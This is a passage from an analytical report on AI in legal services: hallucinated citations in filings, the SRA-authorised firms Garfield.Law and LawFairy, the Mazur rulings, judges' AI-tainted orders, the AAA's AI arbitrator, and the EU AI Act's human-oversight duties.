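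The penalties can also be harsher for them in practice. In the Tenth Circuit's *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), Rashonna Moore, who represented herself, appealed the dismissal of her employment discrimination claims. The court ruled against her because she had filed her original complaint too late, and held in the alternative that it would dismiss the appeal for her misuse of generative AI. She would have lost anyway, and one case does not establish a pattern. But for somebody with a good claim, dismissal would be a far heavier penalty than Amarsingh's $1,000.

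Exempting people without lawyers would be unfair to their opponents, who have to answer the invented cases and may not have a lawyer either. Courts could reduce the burden on both by checking every citation against a legal database when a document arrives, and returning the document with a list of the cases the database can't find. Filers would then have a few days to correct it before any penalty applied. The check would cost little per filing and treat lawyers and everyone else alike, but people would still have to judge whether the real cases support the argument.

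## Law firms that deliver their service through AI

At Garfield.Law, clients deal with software from the first letter until the trial, whereas the lawyers who filed invented cases were mostly using AI inside an ordinary practice. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised the firm in May 2025 to help businesses recover debts of up to £10,000. A solicitor is responsible for everything the software produces. No English rule says that a solicitor must approve each document, but Garfield's founder currently reads them all.

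### From an unpaid invoice to a trial

Philip Young, a former commercial litigator, built Garfield with the physicist Daniel Long after helping his plumber brother-in-law chase customers who would not pay. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes the process. The client uploads the invoice and any contract. The software checks whether the claim is still within the legal time limit and uses the public register of companies to check whether the debtor is solvent. The client then picks a "polite chaser" for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50.

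If the debtor replies, the software asks the client about the reasons given and drafts a response. If the debtor still does not pay, the software can issue a court claim, apply for judgment if the debtor ignores it, or answer a defence. For a trial, it prepares the bundle of evidence and a written outline of the argument. The client must approve each step and checks the facts in a letter before it goes out.

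Garfield combines language models with fixed rules that Young drew from years of practice. In *Garfield Law*, an August 2025 podcast from the American Arbitration Association, Young and Long explain that the models pick out facts such as the date and amount of an invoice. Ordinary code then applies the legal limits, and the rules control what the models may do next.

Writing legal rules into code makes it harder for a model to invent a legal step, but the code will still give a wrong answer if it starts from a wrong fact. English law generally allows six years to sue for a contractual debt. Suppose in December 2026 the model misreads a due date of June 2020 as June 2021. The code would apply the six-year limit correctly and let through a claim that is already too late. The client knows when the bill was due but may not realise that the date matters.

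### What the regulator demanded

Young said the SRA's review took eight months. China Newsweek's *“你的钱，可以讨回来了”* (2026) puts it at 18 months, perhaps counting earlier preparation. In its announcement, the SRA said it had looked for ways to check the quality of the work, keep client information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. It also said the firm would watch claims more closely in the first months. According to China Newsweek, the regulator also examined whether investors might push the firm to take on cases too quickly.

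Garfield's software is not allowed to propose case law, which rules out the error behind most of the court sanctions. This restriction limits Garfield little, because small debt disputes usually depend on what the parties agreed and did. Young told the American Arbitration Association that the SRA would accept performance at the level of a reasonably competent human. Garfield reports to the SRA every quarter.

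### Who checks the documents

None of the published conditions requires a solicitor to read every document. In May 2025 Young was reading them all, although the Law Society Gazette pointed out that this would not be viable if the service became popular. Young planned to switch to "risk-based sampling" once confident in the results. After the firm had been operating for several months, Young told Legal Futures (*Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*) that a solicitor still checked each document before it went out, and that the firm would hire more solicitors if one could not handle the volume.

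Garfield had still not switched to sampling by August 2026, when China Newsweek reported that Young, the firm's only lawyer, was reviewing everything, some of it in seconds. Robbie (2026) writes in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* that no lawyer oversaw the pre-trial work in Garfield's first court case, which contradicts what Young has said throughout.

Garfield had handled about 700 claims by then, roughly two per working day. Even if each claim produced ten documents, Young could spend ten minutes on each document and finish a day's reviews in under four hours. The quick reviews therefore probably reflect simple letters or trust in the software more than a shortage of time. A few seconds is enough to check that a chaser letter is polite and names a debtor, but not to compare it with the invoice, so Garfield relies on the client for that.

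At least one error seems to have passed both checks. Before the firm's first trial, the client's barrister noticed that Garfield had miscalculated the interest on the debt and asked for a correction. Interest is arithmetic, so fixed rules ought to calculate it correctly, and a client has little reason to question the figure.

### One trial and about 700 claims

That trial took place at Wandsworth County Court on 14 May 2026. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance consultant, claimed £7,000 in unpaid fees under an oral agreement. Garfield wrote the letter before claim, the claim, the reply to a counterclaim and four witness statements, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. The judge awarded Taquidir the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim.

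Taquidir brought about 150 pages of evidence, while the other side's human lawyer brought five. But the barrister, Dominic Li, argued the case at the hearing. Li told China Newsweek that the judge asked the defendant whether Taquidir had really agreed to work for nothing. In writing, the question looks like a routine confirmation, but Li heard doubt in the judge's voice. Li thinks no current AI could have noticed that doubt and adjusted the argument.

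One win with a good barrister is weak evidence of how well the software works. Garfield's figures cover more cases but are hard to interpret. By mid-2026 the firm had "recovered or resolved" over £500,000 from more than 600 claims, an average of about £800 for each claim started. Debtors contested only about 1% of claims, and Taquidir's was the only one to reach trial.

These figures show that debtors usually pay or settle, but some may not have owed the money. A person might pay a disputed £300 because fighting it would mean a day off work. The debtor approves nothing in Garfield's process, and a debtor who ignores the court papers can lose without a judge hearing the evidence. Young reasonably argues that defendants benefit from properly presented claims, but a well-presented claim can still be wrong. Somebody would have to check a sample of the uncontested claims to find out how many were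 wrong, as with insurance denials that nobody appeals.

The one direct comparison of Garfield with a human was made for a Channel 4 documentary. The software and a trainee solicitor each prepared court papers for a builder who was owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours and cost £1,080 including tax, while Garfield took under ten minutes and cost £120. The trainee's supervisor, who did not know who had written which, preferred the trainee's papers because they contained more information, and thought a judge would have to ask "quite a few questions" about Garfield's. The builder would still have chosen the AI. The £960 saved is about a fifth of the debt, so this is a sensible choice if Garfield's papers would also have won.

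Alex Cook, senior partner at Helix Law, argues that old-fashioned templates and mail merges can achieve much the same in claims like these. That may be true of the chaser letters, but it is less plausible for four witness statements about an oral agreement.

### LawFairy and fixed rules

The SRA authorised a second technology-only firm, LawFairy, in early 2026. Its founder, Raj Panasar, a former corporate lawyer, wrote the immigration rules into software as fixed decision paths. For £149, a user answers questions and receives a report on whether they qualify for a visa, settlement or citizenship. The service opened on 2 April, covering more than 55 immigration and nationality routes, according to LawFairy (2026). The Law Society Gazette reports that it uses generative AI for the interface, but that the coded rules alone determine the legal result. Users who want advice on what to do next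 go to other law firms.

A language model may handle 500 similar cases correctly and make a mistake in the next, so a reviewer has to look at individual documents. Fixed rules give the same answer whenever the facts are the same, so after checking one applicant's report, a reviewer gains nothing by checking another with identical facts. A wrong rule would give all of those applicants a wrong result. The useful human work is therefore to test the rules before release and again whenever the law changes.

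Panasar told Legal Futures, in *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*, that lawyers and others had tested the system thousands of times and that it does not require ongoing supervision. The testing is reassuring, but it does not show that supervision is unnecessary. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow over a million combinations of answers. Most of these will not affect the result, but the rare ones that do are the easiest to leave out of a test. Someone also has to watch for changes in the law.

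The SRA's guidance *Effective supervision*, revised in June 2026, includes a fictional example of a firm relying on an outdated template. The firm uses a detailed template to advise clients on leases. A property developer changes its standard lease, but nobody updates the template. The paralegals don't understand that they also need to read the leases, and the supervising partner samples none of the advice. Clients get wrong advice for over five years, and the firm is fined £15,000. LawFairy's software would also keep applying an outdated rule until somebody changed it.

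Fixed rules also depend on the user to describe the facts correctly. Software can easily add up the days that an applicant for citizenship has spent abroad. But applicants must also be of good character, and whether an old police caution counts against them is partly a matter of judgement. Panasar says that in regulated legal work an outcome "is either right or wrong", which fits counting days much better than judging character. A person should review any case that depends on a judgement of character, and a sample of the users' answers.

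### A responsible solicitor, but no reserved decision

English regulation makes individuals responsible and lets the firm design its own checks. The SRA holds Garfield's named solicitors responsible for all the firm's outputs and "for anything that goes wrong". SRA rules also require at least one person with three years' experience as a lawyer to supervise a firm's regulated work. Arizona's law on insurance denials, by contrast, requires a medical director to review each case. If Young checked only a sample of Garfield's outputs, the client would still be in the loop, approving each step, but the solicitor would only be on the loop, overseeing the system without checking every output.

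The *Mazur* litigation put this approach in doubt. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six kinds of legal work, including the "conduct of litigation", for authorised people and makes it a crime for anyone else to do them. In *Mazur*, a law firm employee who was not a solicitor had run much of a case under supervision. In 2025 the High Court ruled that such employees may support a solicitor who conducts litigation but may not conduct it themselves, even under supervision.

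Young replied that Garfield was unaffected, since software is not a "person" and so cannot conduct litigation under the Act. But somebody has to be conducting it, and the firm still needs to show that this is the solicitor. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, asked the SRA for urgent advice on AI that makes key decisions in a case (Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur on AI*). The ruling kept litigation away from experienced but unqualified staff, which also encouraged firms to give the work to software. Young said that several high-volume firms had approached Garfield because they saw its model as a way to stay viable.

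The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 31 March 2026. *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), the court's summary of its judgment, defines the "conduct of litigation" as the tasks involved, and to "carry on" that conduct as to direct, control and take responsibility for them. An unqualified employee may therefore do the tasks for a solicitor, who still carries on the litigation and must supervise the employee properly. Some work needs the solicitor's approval before each step, but for routine work it may be enough to meet the employee regularly and check a sample of their work.

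The parties also broadly agreed that tasks such as work before a claim starts, legal advice about court proceedings, letters to the other side and gathering evidence are unlikely to count as conducting litigation. Young estimates that letters before action resolve 70% to 80% of cases, so most of Garfield's cases may end before the reserved work begins. A company with no solicitors could probably sell software that writes the same letters.

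A chatbot company could probably not run a user's court case. The Court of Appeal discussed two earlier cases in which people without lawyers had handed their litigation to an unauthorised helper. They had a right to conduct their own cases but not to delegate them. The company would face the same objection unless a court accepted that its software is only a tool the user operates.

*Mazur* was about human employees, so it applies to software only by analogy. By that analogy, Garfield could check only a sample of routine claims, as long as a solicitor really controls the process. The SRA's guidance calls for "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement" of AI-generated work, but does not say that a person must see every item. For staff who do low-risk, standardised work, it allows supervisors to check a small sample, which must include work the employee has not flagged.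 The SRA also expects supervisors to talk directly with the people they supervise, which has no obvious equivalent for software.

Akber Datoo, a member of the Law Society's council, worries that the named lawyer will become a "fuse", someone who directs nothing and is there only to absorb a failure. Datoo imagines a system that chooses the next step, drafts the document and files it, while the lawyer reviews the work in name only. Under the Court of Appeal's reasoning, a lawyer who directs nothing should not count as carrying on the litigation. But if software cannot carry it on either, it is unclear who has broken the law.

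This is less of a worry while Young runs Garfield, because a founder can stop the service without asking anyone. A salaried solicitor responsible for 50,000 claims a year, at a firm that budgets two minutes for each, would have the same liability and much less control. The SRA's guidance offers some help. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* describes an example in which a solicitor with other cases to run looks at the work of ten paralegals every few months. The SRA would not accept this as effective supervision, but it has yet to publish a similar example about software.

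### Why the model is harder to copy in the United States

An American version of Garfield would run into trouble from the start, because most states treat advice on a person's own legal problem as the practice of law, which only licensed lawyers may do. In England, anyone may give most kinds of legal advice, though immigration advice is an exception.

Most states also forbid non-lawyers to own a share of a law firm, so Long, a physicist, and Garfield's outside investors could not hold shares in an ordinary American one. Lawyers could still build similar software inside a firm they owned and supervise its work, but they could not sell shares to investors to pay for it. Bridget McCormack, president of the American Arbitration Association, told Young in August 2025 that she did not know of a single US jurisdiction ready to approve a service like Garfield.

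Arizona and Utah come closest to allowing law firms that deliver their service through AI. Arizona abolished its ban on outside ownership in 2021 and now licenses firms that non-lawyers own, but these licences do not let software practise law. Utah's Supreme Court has run a regulatory sandbox for legal services since 2020, separate from the one that covers AI prescription renewals. In this sandbox, the court can relax both the ownership rule and the ban on unlicensed practice for companies it approves.

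Elsewhere, companies can sell forms and general legal information, and regulators may step in only after customers have relied on what they bought. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. By contrast, the SRA asked Garfield about quality before the firm opened.

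### Cheap claims and scarce attention

The case for firms like Garfield is that many creditors never bring small claims because a lawyer's fees would take up too much of the debt. The winner of an English small claim generally cannot recover legal fees from the loser. Young puts uncollected small debts in England at £6 billion to £23 billion a year, depending on the survey, though cost can't be the reason for all of them.

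Taquidir paid Garfield about £400, plus £800 in court fees. Li charged just under £1,000, more than twice as much as Garfield. China Newsweek puts a conventional lawyer's fee for such a case at £1,500 to £3,000. Young says that without Garfield the case "would not have existed", and that it created work for the lawyers on both sides.

The low prices pay for little human attention. At the £225 an hour that the trainee's firm charged, £2 for a letter buys 32 seconds of a person's time, and £7.50 buys two minutes. Young expects that people with higher-value claims will still want human lawyers. If so, the clients with the smallest claims will get the least human review, although £7,000 can matter more to a freelancer than £7 million to a bank.

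For someone who would otherwise have given up or asked a free chatbot, 32 seconds of a solicitor's time is an improvement. But cheap services also attract people who could have paid for more, like the builder in the documentary. For them, the software replaces a person who would have spent four hours on the case.

Firms could reserve their solicitors' time for the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, regardless of how much money is at stake. Garfield already does some of this, since Young spends the most time checking defended claims. LawFairy tells users to seek advice earlier if it identifies them as vulnerable. Prioritising cases by potential harm will matter more if Garfield moves into housing disrepair, which Young has named as a possible next step. A tenant's claim over a damp flat may be worth only £1,500, but the damp may be making a child ill. Under the SRA's guidance, firms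 should consider the client's vulnerability and the harm that bad work could cause, so a firm would struggle to justify choosing which files to check by the size of the claim alone.

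## Judges and arbitrators who use AI to reach decisions

A debtor who thinks Garfield's software got a claim wrong can ask a judge to review it. But courts have begun to use AI too, and so have arbitrators, who are private decision-makers whose rulings the parties agree to accept. Since November 2025 the American Arbitration Association has offered an AI that drafts the ruling in some construction disputes for a human arbitrator to approve. Judges in several countries may use AI for parts of their work but must decide the case themselves.

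### Why the right answer may not be enough

Suppose a program could predict, 99% of the time, how a panel of experienced judges would rule on an eviction. A tenant who lost would still want to know why, and would need the reasons in order to appeal. Giving reasons also disciplines judges, who may discover while writing that the evidence does not support the result.

Language models can write fluent reasons, so this argument alone no longer excludes machines. A better argument rests on the judge's authority over the tenant, who did not choose the judge and must obey the order. In return, the tenant can expect a decision from a legally appointed person who has considered the tenant's side and must answer for the result. Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, thinks judges should meet a higher standard than lawyers because their rulings bind people, according to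 the committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*.

Some cases also have no single right answer. Two good judges might disagree about whether a builder took a "reasonable" time to finish a roof, and the parties then need someone with the authority to settle it.

Judges have never written every word of their opinions themselves, which is a difficulty for this argument. Law clerks, often recent graduates, draft many US opinions, and few people would say the clerks decided those cases. If the judge considered the case and agreed with the draft, the decision is the judge's. Legitimacy therefore depends on what the judge did before signing, which the losing party can rarely find out.

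### Two US judges who withdrew their orders

On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued a ruling in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later the defendants' lawyers wrote to the court about mistakes in it. According to Senator Chuck Grassley's summary of the mistakes, Neals had attributed statements to the defendants that they said they never made, quoted passages that do not appear in the decisions he cited, and misstated the outcomes of some of the cited cases.

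On 20 July Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, his order misquoted statutory text, named parties who were not in the case and referred to declarations by four people with no connection to it. Wingate replaced the order three days later, after the defendants asked for clarification.

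In October, after Grassley wrote to them, both judges explained what had happened. Neals said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and that the release of the decision was a human error. Wingate (2025) said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to pull together public information from the case file. He said an early draft was then published without the usual review, which includes a citation check.

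Reuters (2025) reported that neither ruling went through its chambers' normal review, so these were not cases of a reviewer trusting the AI too much. Wingate did not say whether he had read the draft himself before it became a court order. Whether he read it matters more for legitimacy than which software the clerk used.

Wingate now has a second clerk review each draft before it reaches him, and staff attach a printed copy of every cited case. Neals put his ban on AI drafting in writing and added several levels of review, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Neals's chambers and the law firm Butler Snow already had policies against AI research, but someone at each ignored them. Wingate's requirement to attach printed cases is harder to ignore, because anyone can see when a copy is missing.

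In both cases, the other side's lawyers found the errors by reading the ruling closely. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) advises anyone who loses to check the decision for invented material, because checking costs less than an appeal. The federal courts keep no statistics on rulings withdrawn for such errors, so nobody knows how many similar errors have gone unnoticed.

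The courts had sent interim guidance on AI to all federal judges and their staff on 31 July, eleven days after Wingate's order. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), the guidance cautions against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI, including deciding cases, and recommends extreme caution on novel legal questions. It also advises users to verify everything the AI produces and to consider whether to disclose its use. These are suggestions, and each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

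### What the rules reserve to the judge

Colombia's Constitutional Court, China's Supreme People's Court and the senior judges of England and Wales have all addressed the same question.

| Rule | What the judge must do | What AI may do |
|---|---|---|
| China, Supreme People's Court opinion, 2022 | Make the decision, however advanced the technology becomes | Provide results for reference |
| Colombia, ruling T-323, 2024 | Reason and decide; disclose and check any use of AI | Support the judge's work |
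| England and Wales, judicial guidance, 2025 version | Take personal responsibility for everything issued in the judge's name | Summarise and help with administration; not recommended for legal research or analysis |
| US federal courts, interim guidance, 2025 | Decide the case and verify AI output | Other tasks, with care |

In Colombia, a mother wanted her autistic son's health insurer to cover his therapy without charging fees. In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena ruled for the boy and included in the judgment ChatGPT's answer that autistic children were exempt from such fees. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached the decision before consulting ChatGPT. It held that AI cannot replace a judge's reasoning and told the body that runs the judiciary to issue guidelines on using AI.

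The Colombian court therefore looked at the order of events. China's opinion has a firm rule on who decides but much less detail on how. It also encourages courts to use more AI, and since 2024 judges in Shenzhen have had a language model that helps with every stage from filing to drafting the judgment. A judge there who signs a draft after a quick look has formally made the decision.

English judges do not generally have to disclose their use of AI, but some choose to. In a 2025 tax case, *Evans v HMRC*, Judge Christopher McNall explained that he had used AI to summarise the documents, had checked the summaries and had not used it for legal research. He thought the case was suitable because he was deciding a procedural question on paper and did not have to judge any witness's honesty.

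When judges disclose that they have used AI, other people can object to how they used it. In 2024 the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom published chatbots' answers to the question of whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping". In The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Daniel Ho of Stanford criticises the assumption that a chatbot is a "lookup engine for American English", because developers tune models to give particular kinds of answer. If Newsom had consulted the chatbots privately, nobody could have made that criticism of his opinion.

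State courts in the US are also writing rules. New York requires all its judges and court staff to take an initial training course, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff*. The model policy from California Courts (2025) covers judges only for tasks outside their role in deciding cases, and an advisory standard covers that role.

### How the AI arbitrator works

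The American Arbitration Association's AI handles two-party disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without witnesses. Both sides must agree to use it. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the company that brings the claim pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay.

Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and each party confirms or corrects the summary of its own material. The AI then writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, and the parties can comment on it. The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the association's list. The arbitrator edits the AI's summaries of the key issues, gives feedback on its analysis and receives a draft award. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it.

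Letting the parties correct the summaries is a good safeguard, because a builder will notice at once if the AI has left out a change order (a written change to the agreed work). But the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* acknowledges that the parties never see the analysis or the draft award, so they can confirm that the AI understood their arguments but can't challenge how it weighed them. Parties don't see a human arbitrator's drafts either, but comparing the AI's draft with the final award would show them how much the human had changed.

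The association says on its website that the AI "does not make case decisions on its own", but under its rules the parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision". The rules describe the AI's role better, since the arbitrator starts from a proposed result.

The rules require the arbitrator to review the draft and to act diligently and in good faith. They do not expressly require him or her to read the parties' original documents, although diligence surely implies it. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback. At $400 an hour, the whole $2,500 would pay for about six hours of an arbitrator's time, even if the association kept none of it, which is enough to review a short contract and some invoices but not a thousand pages of site records.

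This review is close to the last chance to correct a mistake, because after the award the arbitrator may fix only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. A litigant before Neals or Wingate could appeal, whereas US courts reviewing an arbitration award generally cannot examine the reasoning. The courts can overturn an award if the arbitrator was biased, committed misconduct or exceeded their powers, but the law professor David Horton doubts that an invented citation would be enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

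### Few results so far

Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator had not issued an award by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. The association says "early results" show cases finishing 20–25% faster and costing at least 35% less. But it gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, and attributed them to "early testing", so they come from tests rather than completed cases.

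The association has also projected that a typical case will take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a cut of 40–50%. But if both sides use all the time the rules allow, the deadlines add up to 45 business days, or nine weeks, even without the feedback stage or a counterclaim. Most of that time is allotted to the parties, so the AI can save much of it only if they file early.

The association expected to extend the service to other kinds of dispute later in 2026. It already sells a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning to show one party how an arbitrator might decide its case. A company could test several versions of its argument in the simulator and file the one that did best, and the human arbitrator would have no way of knowing.

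### Whether the parties may choose a machine

Two companies in a dispute can already choose almost anyone to decide it, including a surveyor with no legal training. If both prefer a cheap decision from an AI system, a ban would not clearly protect anyone. The law professor Amy Schmitz points out that the 1925 Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. But she doubts that courts would enforce an award no human had signed.

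Consent to an AI arbitrator means less when one side writes the contract. The association expects eventually to move into consumer and employment disputes, where people often accept arbitration clauses without reading them. A worker who agreed to an AI arbitrator in a stack of first-day forms has not chosen one the way two builders have. Consent also can't justify an AI judge in an ordinary court, because defendants there have not agreed to be sued.

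A California bill, SB 574, would bar arbitrators from delegating "any part" of the decision-making process to generative AI. Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* predicts that the bill would make the AI arbitrator "virtually unusable" in the state. The American Arbitration Association opposes it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The bill passed the state Senate in January 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 574* still described it as a proposed law on 2 October.

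The bill also bars AI from replacing the arbitrator's "independent analysis" of the facts, law and evidence. This is a better test than the ban on delegation because an arbitrator who studied the file before opening the draft could pass it. Horton warns that federal arbitration law might override a complete ban.

Courts have not yet settled whether an arbitrator's use of AI to decide a case invalidates the award. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man challenged his arbitration award, accusing the arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the case. A federal court in California dismissed the challenge in December 2025 because it had no jurisdiction, so it did not rule on the question.

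### People who wait years for a judge

India's courts have a backlog of over 50 million cases. Long delays like these are the best argument for letting AI decide some cases. A tenant who has waited four years to recover a deposit may be better off with a fairly reliable answer next week than with a judge's answer after the landlord has gone bankrupt. The argument is much weaker for the AI arbitrator, whose customers would otherwise wait about ten weeks.

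As of late 2026, no court appears to let AI decide small claims by itself. Estonia is often named as the exception. *Wired* reported in 2019 that Estonia planned a "robot judge" for disputes under €7,000, but the country's justice ministry denied this in 2022.

A court could let AI rule first and give either side the right to a fresh hearing before a judge. But if tenants used that right as rarely as patients appeal insurers' denials, many wrong rulings would stand unless judges also reheard a random sample of unchallenged cases.

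### AI and judges on the same cases

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Sympathy influenced the judges, while GPT-4o followed precedent. In a 2026 follow-up based on a different experiment, GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52% for 61 federal judges.

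These results undermine the claim that only a human can apply the law correctly. They are less useful for deciding who should judge, because people disagree about whether sympathy is a fault. Many people would want a judge who extends a deadline for a tenant in hospital, even though this departs from the rule. The experimenters also supplied the facts, which the parties in a real trial often dispute.

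### Starting from a draft

If AI applies the law well, a court might have it draft decisions for the judge to correct. The objection is that the draft has already influenced the judge, who can check each sentence and still not notice a missing argument.

The experiments in which wrong suggestions misled doctors support this worry. Judges and arbitrators may be harder to mislead, because their job involves weighing one-sided documents. But they know which side a lawyer's brief supports, while a draft from a neutral-looking system can favor one side without their knowing it.

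Judges could protect themselves by writing down a provisional result before reading the draft, much as the Cartagena judge decided before asking ChatGPT. The AI arbitrator's process offers some of this protection, because the human edits the summaries of the issues before the AI analyses them, but it does not require the human to reach a result first.

The American Arbitration Association could use its closed cases to measure how much AI drafts influence arbitrators. It would give one group a case file with a draft award for the builder, another the same file with an equally polished draft for the customer, and a third the file alone. If the first two groups mostly signed whichever draft they received, the AI would in effect be deciding the cases.

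## Meaningful human oversight: the legal tests and how to measure it

An arbitrator who signs an AI's draft award without studying the file has formally decided the case. European law addresses this in two ways. The EU's AI Act requires companies to ensure that the people who oversee certain AI systems are able to disagree with those systems. Data protection law gives people extra rights when no human took a real part in a decision about them. Neither law specifies how many errors a reviewer should catch, so an organisation that wants to know whether its oversight works has to measure it.

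### The five abilities in the EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 attaches strict duties to "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do five things. For a radiologist who oversees scan-reading software, they would mean roughly this:

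- Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults. The radiologist should be able to notice that the software has flagged half as many scans since Monday's update.
- Stay aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 82 might be a probability of cancer or only a rank among other scans.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
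- Stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 does not oblige anyone to use these abilities on a given case. It requires people to confirm an output only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must normally verify each match separately. For other systems, a human on the loop may be enough.

Article 26(2) also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that they also need proper support. This duty may matter more than the design rules, because the hospital or insurer decides how many cases a reviewer gets each day. But neither article of the Act mentions time. A developer could specify ten minutes per case in its instructions, which deployers have to follow, but its product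 would then be more expensive to use than a rival's without that requirement.

The duty is also hard to enforce. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, observes that nobody can tell from an output whether the person behind it could have overridden it. An inspector can check that a company named an overseer and ran a training course, but Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, considers this poor evidence that the overseer can override an output. Cigna's doctors had medical licences and could presumably have declined to sign, so they might have passed a formal check of this kind.

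### Which medical, insurance and legal systems the Act covers

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III. Annex III covers eight areas, including essential services and the administration of justice, according to the law firm PLMJ.

| System | High-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI medical devices that need outside assessment, including most software that informs diagnosis or treatment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
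| Triage of emergency patients | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Eligibility for public healthcare, when a public authority or its agent decides | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| A private insurer's refusal to pay a claim | Not named in the list | – |
| Tools that help a judge research or apply the law, and similar tools in arbitration | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
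| A private lawyer's research or drafting tool | Usually not | – |

The insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing but doesn't mention claims, so a private insurer that used a program like nH Predict to end a patient's care might fall outside it. A public insurer that did the same would probably fall under the entry on public healthcare. US states have written laws about the decision that the European list leaves unclear.

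The entry on justice covers AI used by a judicial authority or on its behalf to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to the facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, so an AI arbitrator like the American Arbitration Association's would probably be high-risk in Europe. Private lawyers act for clients, not for the court, so a program that finds precedents can be high-risk in the version sold to courts but unregulated by these articles in the version sold to law firms.

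This makes some sense, since a judge can reject a lawyer's argument, while the parties have to obey the judge. It is less convincing when a lawyer's software misses a deadline, because no judge will then consider the client's claim on its merits. That client has to rely on the lawyer's professional duties.

A judge who consults an ordinary chatbot is a harder case, because the classification depends on what the developer intended the system for. A court that turns a general chatbot into a tool for applying the law may take on the developer's duties itself. Normally the original developer would then have to help with documents and technical access. But under the 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the developer can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its product into a high-risk system. The developer could do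 this in its terms of use, leaving the court to document the model without help.

Systems on the list are exempt from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only sort files. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the exemption never applies to systems that profile people. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, summarising draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, says that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is classified as high-risk. Bauer reads the draft more narrowly, as saying that adding a person makes no difference if that person can't in fact overturn the output. Even the final guidelines will not settle the matter, because they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*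 (2026) acknowledge.

### When the duties apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, according to the National Law Review. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same dates. Many guides still give 2 August 2026, the original date for most of the rules. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management.

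The Act will cover systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although developers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private clinic that buys scan-reading software in July 2028 could therefore use it indefinitely without these duties, as long as the developer does not significantly change its design. Developers update such software often, as Vara did during the German screening study, so how long the clinic stays exempt will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

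The Commission may also limit some of the Act's requirements for medical devices, including Article 14, where existing product law protects patients equally well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify how. This power does not cover the deployer's duty in Article 26, so hospitals will have to assign competent overseers whatever the Commission decides about Article 14's design requirements.

### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

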